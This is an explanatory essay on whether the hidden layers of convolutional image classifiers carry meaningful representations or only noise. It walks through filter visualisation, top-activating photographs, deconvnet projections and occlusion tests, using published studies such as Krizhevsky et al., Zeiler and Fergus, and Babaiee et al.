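# Visualising the internal representations of image networks to test whether they are meaningless noise

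## The claim that an image network's hidden layers hold only noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The best-studied kind is the convolutional neural network, which turns pixels into a label through a sequence of layers. The layers between the pixels and the label are called hidden layers. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the layers compute. When such networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, it was unclear how much a person would recognise in their hidden layers.

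The noise hypothesis is that hidden activations have no regular relation to image content that a person could describe. People also say informally that the representations are gibberish. "Noise" here means something like encrypted text, which has a definite source but looks like static to anyone without the key. Nobody is suggesting that the activations are random like coin tosses, because a trained classifier normally produces the same hidden numbers every time it processes the same photograph.

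### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers.

The first layer slides filters over this grid. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, say three pixels by three. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and applies the rectifier, max(x, 0), which replaces any negative number with zero:

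activation at (i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · p(i + u, j + v, c))

p stands for the pixel values and w for the filter's weights, and the sum runs over the positions (u, v) inside the filter and the three colours c. Suppose there is only one colour, b = 0, and each of the filter's three rows is −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the activation is 0. Over a patch that goes from dark (0.1) on the left to bright (0.9) on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. Reversing the patch changes the sum to −2.4, which the rectifier sets to 0. This filter detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

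A channel is the map of one filter's responses across all positions. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, and a three-by-three filter in the next layer spans all of them, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. A unit is a hidden element of the network that outputs a number, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. In a convolutional layer, "unit" can mean a whole channel or a single position in it, and failing to specify which causes much confusion.

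Pooling shrinks the channels between some layers, typically by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling and depth together widen the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. A position in a first-layer channel depends on 3 × 3 pixels. After a pooling step and a second 3 × 3 convolution, a position depends on 8 × 8 pixels. In much later layers, the receptive field can cover most of the image. This widening is the basis for the usual intuition that these networks detect edges first, then textures such as fur, and eventually the difference between a golden retriever and a Labrador. Wider receptive fields make that progression possible but don't guarantee it.

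The last layer computes one score per label, each a weighted sum of the activations below it, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training starts with random weights. For each labelled photograph, it computes a loss, usually −log of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the final answer, so training corrects the hidden units according to which way each activation should have moved to improve that answer, without specifying what any unit should represent.

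### Why noise was a fair guess

Nobody has a blueprint to compare a trained image network against. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, Olah, who had led OpenAI's team studying the insides of networks, observed that people cannot write a program to classify images directly, though they can train a network to do it. A programmer who opens a colleague's code expects named variables and a sensible division into steps, because the colleague wrote it for people as well as for the machine. Training does not favour a readable intermediate step over an unreadable one if both lower the loss equally.

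Random initialisation also makes the claim seem more plausible. Each filter is a random pattern before training, and later layers could conceivably learn to use whatever jumbled output the earlier ones produce.

Many different sets of weights also produce the same outputs. Reordering the 64 channels of a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged, and there are about 10^89 such orderings. Doubling a filter's weights and its constant while halving the next layer's weights on its channel also changes nothing at the output, because max(0, 2z) = 2 · max(0, z). Neither change makes the units meaningless, since a unit with a new position or scale still responds to the same things. But if a layer's units could also be mixed together and unmixed further on, a unit that responded to dog faces in one network might respond to a mixture of many things in an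 equivalent network, and there would be no fact about what the layer's individual units mean.

All this makes noise possible without making it likely, because training does not draw at random from the weight settings that fit the data. The lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (Theodosis, 2021) describe a simplicity bias, by which networks learn "simple" features first. Detecting a patch of fur is plausibly a simpler way to reach the label "dog" than using a scrambled code that gives the same answers. But what is simple for a training procedure may not be simple for a person, so the bias makes noise less likely but experiments are still needed to rule it out.

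### Three worries under one name

People who doubt that hidden layers are meaningful may doubt different things, and evidence that resolves one doubt may not address another.

The strong version of the claim, the noise hypothesis, is that activations are unrelated to describable content. If it is right, the photographs that most strongly activate a unit should have no more in common than expected by chance. An image generated to activate the unit should look no more meaningful than one generated for an untrained network, and any damage from switching the unit off should be unpredictable.

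Part of the strong version can be ruled out without an experiment. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Researchers call such a weighted combination of a layer's units a direction (a single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight). If the network correctly labels photographs of dogs that were not in its training data, then the direction that produces the dog score is systematically related to dogs. The strong version could therefore be true only of single units or earlier layers. The earlier layers must also carry information about the dog, since the label depends on the pixels only through them, but that information could be scrambled.

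A more moderate doubt is that a layer as a whole may hold meaningful information while its individual units are arbitrary, like one choice of coordinate axes among many. If so, a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of units, should look just as meaningful as a single unit. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported roughly this in 2013. Galleries of pictures of "what unit 37 detects" would then be misleading even when each picture looked sensible.

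The content may also be regular and useful but unlike human concepts. A unit of this kind would pass every test of reliability. The same images would activate it each time, and removing it would make the network worse at assigning particular labels. Yet no short description would cover what it responds to, and any proposed description would fail on new images. This doubt is the hardest to test by looking at visualisations, because a picture that resembles a dog's ear may show only the part of the feature that a person can notice.

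Defenders of the strong version are hard to find in print. The closest complaints are about opacity. *MIRI's approach*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research programme, says that researchers were pushing deep networks forward without a solid idea of what goes on "beneath the hood", though many were already working on tools to remedy this. The blog SlateStarCodex makes a more sweeping remark about a prisoner whom an algorithm has denied parole: "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle".

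The blog post *Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) disputes that remark. The blogger argues that a trained network is hard to understand mostly because the information it encodes is complex, as with a tax code, and that one can always write out a decision as a sum of weighted terms, perhaps twenty of them and perhaps a thousand. This is a good answer to "impossible in principle", but it doesn't address the noise hypothesis, because one could write out the same sort of formula for a network of random weights. Testing that hypothesis requires finding out whether the terms in the formula correspond to anything in the picture.

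### The 2015 exchange about "natural" representations

An unusually clear early argument about this claim took place in November 2015 on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments under a post by Kaj Sotala (2015), *[link] New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*. Sotala argued that a learning algorithm with a fairly simple task, such as telling valid English sentences from invalid ones, will as a side effect build an internal representation that captures many regularities of the world.

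One commenter had not yet seen a paper that convincingly showed networks learning "natural" representations, and linked two papers on adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them) as evidence that they don't. The commenter also mentioned a classifier that had labelled a leopard-print sofa a leopard. A defender answered that people who see a picture for only about a tenth of a second also make mistakes, and that a fair comparison must hold viewing time equal. The reply was that a leopard-print sofa is not an edge case for a person. Both have a point, but the sofa is poor evidence that the hidden layers hold only noise. The obvious explanation is that the network relied on spotted texture and gave too little weight to shape, which is a bad way to recognise leopards but one that can be clearly described.

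When someone asked the critics to do without the word "natural", one of them proposed four properties that a representation should have before it earns the name:

1. It performs well on different datasets from the same domain.
2. It transfers well to new domains.
3. It is robust to changes in the image that nobody can see.
4. It is "canonical": replacing the learned features with a random invertible linear mixture of them makes performance worse.

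The critic knew of many papers in which features had pleasant interpretations, but held that the representations failed obvious tests of this kind every time they were analysed thoroughly.

The defence had some evidence on the first two properties. Researchers had trained image classifiers to output a position in a space of word meanings, so that pictures of dogs land near the word "dog". A group at Stanford trained such a system on eight classes and then gave it pictures of cats and trucks, two classes it had not been trained on. The cats landed near "dog" and "cat", and the trucks near "truck" and "automobile". A group at Google did the same with a thousand training classes. If the activations had no orderly relation to content, the system would be unlikely to place an unfamiliar animal near related ones. The result is weaker evidence on whether networks arrive at human concepts unaided,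 because the word space was built from human text and so already contained the human arrangement.

The third property, fragility, is a reason not to trust a representation, but it does not by itself show that the representation is meaningless. A bathroom scale that gives a wild reading when someone taps it is a bad scale, but its dial still tracks weight when no one does.

Most of the argument was about the fourth property. The critic's reason for it was that a single unit cannot be specially meaningful if a random combination of units is equally so, because a random combination of cats, dogs and a hundred other things has no meaning to speak of. For a network without rectifiers the worry is exactly right. Let the hidden layer be h = W₁x and the output y = W₂h. Choose any invertible matrix M. Then

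y = W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x,

so a network whose hidden layer is the mixture Mh gives the same output for every input. The blogger angkul draws the moral for the case where M is a rotation: the units of a purely linear network are arbitrary axes, and no single one is inherently meaningful.

The reply was that real networks apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, which gives the units a preferred basis. For example, two hidden units might have sums a and b before the rectifier, with (a, b) = (−1, 1) for one image and (−1, −1) for another. The rectifier turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can tell the images apart. If the two units instead computed a + b and a − b, their sums would be (0, −2) for the first image and (−2, 0) for the second. The rectifier would turn both into (0, 0), and no later layer could recover the difference. Because the rectifier acts along the units'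 axes, the choice of axes affects the computation.

Mixing the activations after the rectifier is different, because the next layer can absorb M⁻¹ into its own weights and produce the same output. The fourth test doesn't specify whether the next layer may readjust in this way, and in neither case does the result show whether a unit responds to dogs. If the next layer's weights stay fixed, a random mixture will ruin the output of practically any network, so the test is too easy to pass. If they can readjust, a mixture after the rectifier does no harm, so the test is impossible to pass.

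The critic first conceded that the fourth property needed more careful wording and then, after talking it over with others, accepted the point about the preferred basis. The critic still wanted someone to explain why the preferred basis ends up as meaningful as it does, but now called this a "much more minor objection". I think that was the right place for the argument to stop.

A preferred basis gives individual units a special role in the network's computation, but only looking at them can show whether they also mean anything to a person.

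### Alien concepts

Even if the units turn out to be regular, people might misread the regularity. Sotala also wrote about this possibility in 2015, in a series of posts on whether an AI would share human concepts. He started from a 2012 proposal by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom to confine an AI with rules such as "stay within this lead box". Since "this lead box" is hard to define rigorously, one might instead teach the concept by feedback, marking some behaviour as good and some as bad. The problem, as Sotala reports it, is that humans generalise from such lessons in similar ways partly because they share a genetic design, which the machine would lack.

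Sotala was fairly hopeful about the early stages. He suggested that there may be a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that quite different learners may converge on it. He also proposed recording a person's brain activity and the machine's activations for the same concepts to see whether one can translate between the two. Shinkareva and colleagues had done something similar between people in 2011. They trained a classifier on the brain activity of all but one participant as they read words for tools and dwellings. The classifier could then use the remaining participant's brain response to drawings to distinguish the two categories, reliably for 8 of the 12 participants.

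Sotala treated a concept as a region in a space of qualities, as "blue" is a region in the space of hue, saturation and brightness. He worried that a system that later acquired new dimensions could satisfy every old criterion for a concept and still depart from what people would have wanted. For example, a creature in a flat world might learn that a certain rectangle is forbidden, and then discover height. Its original lessons don't settle whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or can be climbed over. Landowners met the same problem when aeroplanes arrived, and courts and legislatures had to decide how far up a property extends. One commenter on the series thought the danger was worse than Sotala did, because a very capable system would gain many new dimensions at once, and a search for the best available action would tend to find exactly the cases where its concept and the human one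 differ.

An image classifier is very different from such a system and does not invent new senses for itself, but it has a milder form of the same problem. A direction in a hidden layer may match the human category "dog" on every photograph a researcher has tried and fail to match it on the next. Anyone who hopes to make AI safer by reading its internal representations therefore needs evidence that the name they have given to a unit is correct, as well as evidence that the representations are orderly.

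### The order of the tests

The first layer's filters are a sensible place to start because they need the least interpretation. They act directly on pixels, so they can be printed as small pictures. Deeper filters act on other channels and make no sense as pictures, so the next step is to search a collection of photographs for those that most excite a chosen unit, and then to generate an image that excites it. Both methods can produce attractive pictures that aren't evidence of meaningful representations, so both need controls with untrained networks, random directions and networks retrained from scratch. Random directions are the most important control for the doubt about axes.

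Pictures that pass the controls still provide only a hypothesis about what a unit does. Researchers can check whether the pictures help people predict the unit's response to new images, then trace the unit through the weights and alter it to see whether the output changes as it should if the hypothesis is right. Finally, they can try to make the network fail, using adversarial examples and different images that produce matching activations. These last tests are the most likely to reveal features that people have misread.

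## Looking at the filters of the first layer

One can print a first-layer filter as a picture because its weights multiply pixels. A filter that covers 11 × 11 pixels has 121 weights each for red, green and blue, just as a colour picture of that size has 121 values for each. A second-layer filter instead has one slice of weights for each first-layer channel. A large weight in slice 17 means only that the filter responds to whatever channel 17 responds to, so there is no sensible colour in which to print it. Fleuret's lecture handout *Looking at parameters* accordingly calls the method quite reasonable in the first layer and far less so afterwards.

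The printed filter is also a picture of the input that excites it most. Before the constant and the rectifier, a filter w applied to a patch p gives

w · p = |w| |p| cos θ,

where |w| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers and θ is the angle between them. Among patches of equal length, the sum is largest when θ is zero, which means that the patch is a scaled copy of the filter. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state the rule informally: the unit is most active when the input looks like the weights. (A patch can contain negative numbers because engineers usually subtract an average colour from the image first.)

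Printing the filters takes three steps:

1. Extract the first layer's weights from the trained network. For 96 colour filters of 11 × 11 pixels, this is an array of 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 numbers.
2. Rescale them to displayable values. If m is the largest absolute weight in a filter, then 127.5 × (1 + w/m) maps zero to mid-grey, positive weights to brighter values and negative weights to darker ones.
3. Enlarge each picture without smoothing and tile them all in a grid.

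The rescaling can make a filter whose weights are all nearly zero look as important as a strong one, because it stretches both to full contrast unless the whole layer uses the same m. Smoothing during enlargement is worse, because it turns noise into soft blobs that look learned.

Before training, the grid looks like coloured static. After successful training, most of the pictures are smooth, with stripes, edges and patches of colour. Speckle that remains after training often means that training stopped too early or that the penalty on large weights was too weak. Engineers therefore use the grid as a quick check on training, and Zeiler and Fergus redesigned a famous network's first layer after finding faults in its filters. A speckled grid is poor evidence for the noise hypothesis, because the network may just be badly trained.

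### The same nine weights in a different order

The vertical-edge filter from the previous section, with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), shows what the pictures add to a list of weights. It gives 3 on a patch whose three rows are each (0, 0, 1). It gives 0 on a horizontal edge or a uniform patch, because the values within each row are equal.

Now rearrange the nine weights into the rows (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The new filter has the same mean, the same spread and the same length as the old one, and no histogram could tell them apart. Their responses are very different:

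| Patch | Edge filter | Shuffled filter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, rows (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge, bright bottom row | 0 | 0 |
| Three scattered bright pixels: top middle, middle right, bottom left | 0 | 3 |

The shuffled filter gives 0 for every vertical or horizontal edge, because each of its rows and columns adds up to zero. It responds strongly to a scatter of three dots, and detects that pattern as reliably as the first filter detects edges, but the pattern has no name and rarely matters in a photograph. If the noise hypothesis held at the first layer, trained filters would look like this one.

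### The filters of 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet and published images of the 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. The filters didn't look like noise. Many showed edges or fine stripes at various angles and spacings, and others showed blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre. Neuroscientists use the same functions to describe cells in the primary visual cortex.

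Such pictures are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. If each of the 121 weights in one colour slice had a random sign, the probability that the signs would match a particular edge, positive on one side and negative on the other, would be 2⁻¹²¹, or about 4 in 10³⁷. There are many possible edges, but far too few to make a chance match likely.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors also noticed a pattern they had not designed. They had split the network across two graphics cards, with 48 first-layer filters on each. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one card came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured.

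The first-layer filters of LeNet, a small network trained on images of handwritten digits rather than colour photographs, also look like edges in different orientations. Fleuret prints all 32 of them, each 5 × 5.

This refutes the noise hypothesis for the first layer. "Brightness rises from left to right here" describes image content, and the activation tracks it by simple arithmetic. The pictures are also evidence against the weaker claim that a layer is meaningful only as a whole and its individual units are arbitrary. Before the rectifier, a random weighted combination of first-layer units also has a filter that can be printed, which is the same weighted combination of the 96 pictures. That filter would probably be a muddle of angles, spacings and colours, unlike the individual filters.

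But the first layer is where the noise hypothesis was weakest to begin with, and an edge is a long way from a dog.

### Edges without labels

Edge filters also appear in systems that have never received a label. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They represented each image patch I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and chose both to minimise

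Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ log(1 + (aᵢ/σ)²).

The outer sum in the first term runs over the pixels and measures how badly the patterns reconstruct the patch. The second term is a penalty that favours sparse codes, in which a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. Neither term contains anything specific to edges, objects or categories. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and σ is a scaling constant.

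Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns of 16 × 16 pixels and showed the system patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the patterns had become localised and oriented, with different patterns selective for different scales. Intuitively, this happens because a few well-placed edges can describe an outline crossing a patch, which would otherwise take many pixels.

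The edges came from the photographs rather than from the method itself. Olshausen and Field checked this with artificial images built from known components. When they built the images from isolated pixels, the system learned isolated pixels, and when they used stripes that filled the whole patch, it learned those stripes.

Olshausen and Field also found a reason for caution when judging filters by eye. Principal components are the patterns along which a set of patches varies most, each at right angles to the others. The first few components of natural image patches are striped, but they obtained identical-looking components from images with randomised phases and the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs. Randomising the phases destroys every outline and leaves something like cloudy static. Broad stripes across a whole filter may therefore reflect only the balance of coarse and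 fine detail in photographs, and they are weaker evidence of edges than a short edge-like pattern that fades out inside the frame.

The first layer will pick up image structure even when the labels are misleading. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave every training image a random label, so a picture of a dog was no more likely to be labelled "dog" than a picture of a lorry. A large network can memorise such labels, but it can't learn anything about dogs from them. The researchers then compared two covariance matrices, which are tables of how strongly each pair of pixel positions varies together. One was computed from image patches and the other from the weights in the first-layer filters. For idealised inputs with a bell-curve distribution, they proved that training on random labels leaves the two matrices aligned,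 meaning roughly that the matrices have the same principal components.

Real images fit the idealisation quite well. In a small network with 256 first-layer filters, trained on CIFAR10's tiny photographs, the filters stayed far more closely aligned with the image patches than with a random set of axes, whether the labels were random or real. Maennel and colleagues suggest that even real labels are nearly independent of a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, since a few blue pixels hardly help to decide between a ship and an aeroplane.

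The alignment can also be used to improve early training. A small network was given starting filters built from the statistics of its inputs alone, without labels, and then trained normally. After 100 training steps, its accuracy on test images was 33% with the first layer built this way and 40% with all three convolutional layers, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start.

The alignment that Maennel and colleagues found with random labels concerns principal components, and they note that it is not obvious in individual filters. Olshausen and Field showed that principal components can look the same for photographs and for cloudy static. The random-label result is therefore evidence that the first layer absorbs some image statistics whatever the task, but it doesn't show that random labels produce the same clean edges as real ones. Sparse coding is better evidence that clean edges need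 no labels. A grid of edge filters shows that training has absorbed the structure of photographs, but not that anything in the network corresponds to an object.

### Patterns in deeper filters

Most people who have printed deeper filters have been disappointed. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sampled filters from all layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three ordinary kinds of convolutional network, and saw no structure. This is partly because the structure is easy to miss by eye. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) reports that in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, the slices of one filter tend to be versions of a single "blueprint", differing mainly in strength. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) also reports slices that resemble the standard kernels for blurring an image.

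Depthwise-separable networks, a newer design, have filters that can be displayed as images even in deeper layers. Each spatial, or depthwise, filter covers only one channel, and a separate step then mixes the channels using one weight for each. A depthwise filter is therefore a single two-dimensional grid at any depth. Its image shows which spatial pattern it detects, but not what its input channel represents.

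Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million such filters in each of two sizes, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. For each size they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to one number between 0 and 1. They then generated reconstructions from numbers across that range and labelled the resulting spectrum of shapes by hand. The main shapes were bright spots with dark surrounds, dark spots with bright surrounds, edges, and crosses. The spots are differences of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one), and the edges are the slopes of that function.

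They then counted how many trained 7 × 7 filters came close to some shape in the spectrum, meaning a cosine dissimilarity below 0.3, or a cosine above 0.7. The share was 97% or more in two small versions of ConvNeXt V2, a modern depthwise network, and about 80% in HorNet and MogaNet. It was only 57% in ConvMixer, which is a reason not to call the pattern universal. The cosine between two random 7 × 7 filters usually lies within 0.3 of zero, so random noise would almost never meet the threshold.

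A resemblance could still be superficial, and the best check is to replace the filters and see whether the network still works. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They searched for a minimal set of shapes using a small ConvNeXt V2 model and arrived at eight. In the largest model, they then replaced each of 49,632 filters with the best-fitting of the eight, adjusting only its strength and adding a constant. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random filters instead, it fell to 0.09%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. The eight shapes also worked in HorNet, where accuracy in the larger of two models fell from 83.5% to 78.1%. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaces the learned shapes with idealised ones from a mathematical theory of image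 smoothing, with almost as good results.

The spatial filters deep inside these networks are not noise either, but they don't detect objects. In a companion paper, *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on the man-made classes of ImageNet, froze its depthwise filters, and moved them into a new network trained on the natural classes. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one that had learned its own filters. Shuffling whole filters between layers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and repeatedly reusing only the filters of the first three layers did not lower it at all.

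A filter that works equally well for teapots and terriers can't be what distinguishes them. When the same researchers transferred all 49 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, including the weights that mix channels, the network kept only 92.5% of its accuracy. The two designs differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of what is specific to particular objects is in the mixing weights. Those weights have one number per channel and no spatial arrangement, so they can't be printed as an image.

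## Finding the photographs that excite a hidden unit

One can't print a deep filter as a picture, but one can find out when it responds. The simplest way is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that excite a chosen channel most. Researchers call such photographs dataset examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take photographs that the network did not see in training and run each one through it.
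2. For each photograph, note the channel's largest value and the position where it occurs.
3. Rank the photographs by that value and keep the top few, often nine.
4. Crop each photograph to the receptive field of that position, so that only pixels that could have affected the activation remain.

The crop is as wide as the unit's receptive field, which grows at each layer by (k − 1) × j pixels, where k is the width of the filter or pooling block and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer beneath. For a first-layer filter 7 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time, followed by pooling over blocks 3 wide, the crop is 7 + (3 − 1) × 2 = 11 pixels wide.

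If a channel's responses were meaningless noise, the nine crops that excite it most should look like nine picked at random. Dog breeds make up roughly 12% of ImageNet's thousand labels, so nine random photographs would all show dogs with probability 0.12⁹, or about 5 in a billion. Even one channel whose top nine are all dogs is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

### Which photographs to use

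Held-out photographs are safer than training photographs because a large network can memorise individual training images, and a unit might respond to a memorised image for reasons that apply to no other. Taking only one crop from each photograph also helps, since otherwise a single picture of a chain-link fence could fill all nine places.

The number of photographs matters when a feature is rare. If one photograph in 10,000 contains what a channel detects, a set of 50,000 will contain about five, and the rest of the top nine will be near misses. A set of 1,000 will probably contain none, in which case all nine will be near misses and can easily suggest the wrong theme.

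The top nine photographs are a tiny sample of what the channel does, just 0.018% of a set of 50,000. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect. The inputs that excite the unit less strongly are often very different, and one can't reliably predict them from the top ones. A simple remedy is to divide the range of activations into bands, for example ten, and look at a few random photographs from each.

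In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) count this ability to look across the whole range as a big advantage of photographs over generated images. They studied GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. One generated image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but the photographs that excited it included a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur, so "fur texture" was the better description. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and a short list of top photographs can leave out one of those things. ImageNet's validation set has about 50 photographs for each label, so if a unit responds slightly more to cats than to cars, the top nine photographs can easily all be cats.

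The choice of dataset can also change the apparent theme. The clearest demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), which looked for the sentences that most excited individual units in BERT, a language model. In one dataset, the top sentences for unit 221 strongly suggested song titles. In a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the unit's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many units had a consistent theme within each dataset but not across datasets, so the paper recommends using several. The same could easily happen with images. GoogLeNet's unit for cats, foxes and cars would look like an animal detector in a collection of animal photographs.

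### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

A crop doesn't show which of its pixels mattered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tackled this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse to project one activation back to the pixels. It needs no training of its own because it reuses the classifier's filters:

1. Run the photograph forward to the chosen layer. At each pooling step, record which position in every block held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
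2. Set every activation in the layer to zero except the chosen one.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that the switch recorded and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace any negative number with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which are the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the layer beneath.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels.

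Suppose a pooling block holds 0.2 and 0.9 in its top row and 0.1 and 0.4 in its bottom row. The forward pass keeps 0.9, and the switch records its position, "top right". If a value of 0.5 is later passed back down through the block, it goes to the top right, and the other three positions get zero.

Step 5 adds a copy of each value's filter, multiplied by the value, at the place where the filter had been applied. As Hadji and Wildes (2018) note in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, transposing a filter is not guaranteed to undo it. The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example gives 2.4 on a patch that rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying the filter by 2.4 produces rows of (−2.4, 0, 2.4), which puts the edge in the right place but does not recover the original brightness.

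The deconvnet is closely related to the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the two procedures have almost identical steps but differ at the rectifier. Let y be the number that entered the rectifier on the forward pass, and R the value that reaches it on the backward pass. The gradient passes on R where y was positive and zero elsewhere, whereas the deconvnet passes on max(R, 0) regardless of y.

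### What each layer responded to

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network much like Krizhevsky's on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. They then ran the 50,000 validation photographs through it. For a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, they showed the nine crops that excited each channel most, beside their deconvnet projections.

In layer 2, the channels responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and for birds' legs. In layer 5, channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the features were "far from random, uninterpretable patterns".

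The projections sometimes suggested a theme that was hard to see in the crops. For example, the nine crops for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but their projections showed grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

The increasing variety of poses fits another of their experiments, in which they shifted, rotated and rescaled five images. Small changes greatly altered the activations of layer 1 but had much less effect on those of layer 7. The network's output was stable when they shifted or rescaled an image, but generally not when they rotated it.

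They also tracked the top projections during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, but the upper layers took 40 to 50. The upper layers of a half-trained network may therefore look muddled and be a poor guide to the finished network.

The sequence from edges to objects doesn't always start in the first layer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained a network without pooling layers and found that the usual striped edge filters appeared only in its third layer.

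### Covering parts of the photograph

A channel that responds to dog faces should respond less when something hides the face. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording, for each position of the square, the total activation of the strongest layer-5 channel and the probability of the correct label. When the square covered the region that appeared in the channel's projection, the channel's activation dropped sharply. This is better evidence than the projections because the test changes the image and measures the result.

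In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face greatly reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and when the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

The other two examples, however, show that a channel can have a clear meaning without being the main reason for the network's answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of several people and a dog, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the label depended on the dog. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn against assuming that a unit with an obvious preference must be responsible for a clearly defined part of the task.

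The grey square's borders are edges, which these networks are very sensitive to, so the square can itself excite some channels while hiding what excites others. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that later researchers filled the square with random pixels to reduce this risk.

Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to test whether the network treats a part, such as an eye, the same way in different photographs. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part in each, and subtracted the new activations from the old. For every pair of dogs, they counted how often the signs of these differences disagreed. Less disagreement means that hiding the part changed the activations more consistently.

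| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering a random region. This difference almost disappeared in layer 7. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

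This is only weak evidence that the network represents eyes and noses. There were just five dogs, and the ranges for the nose and the random regions overlap. The comparison also favours the network, because two dogs' eyes look alike while two random regions may not. Even a layer that detected only dark round blobs would probably do well. Scores for an untrained network would have shown how much of the effect came from the photographs alone, but Zeiler and Fergus gave none.

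### A better network and new datasets

Pictures of hidden layers would be unlikely to help anyone improve a network if they were meaningless. Zeiler and Fergus visualised the first two layers of Krizhevsky's design and found two faults. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer had aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. The likely cause was the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, which was 4 pixels.

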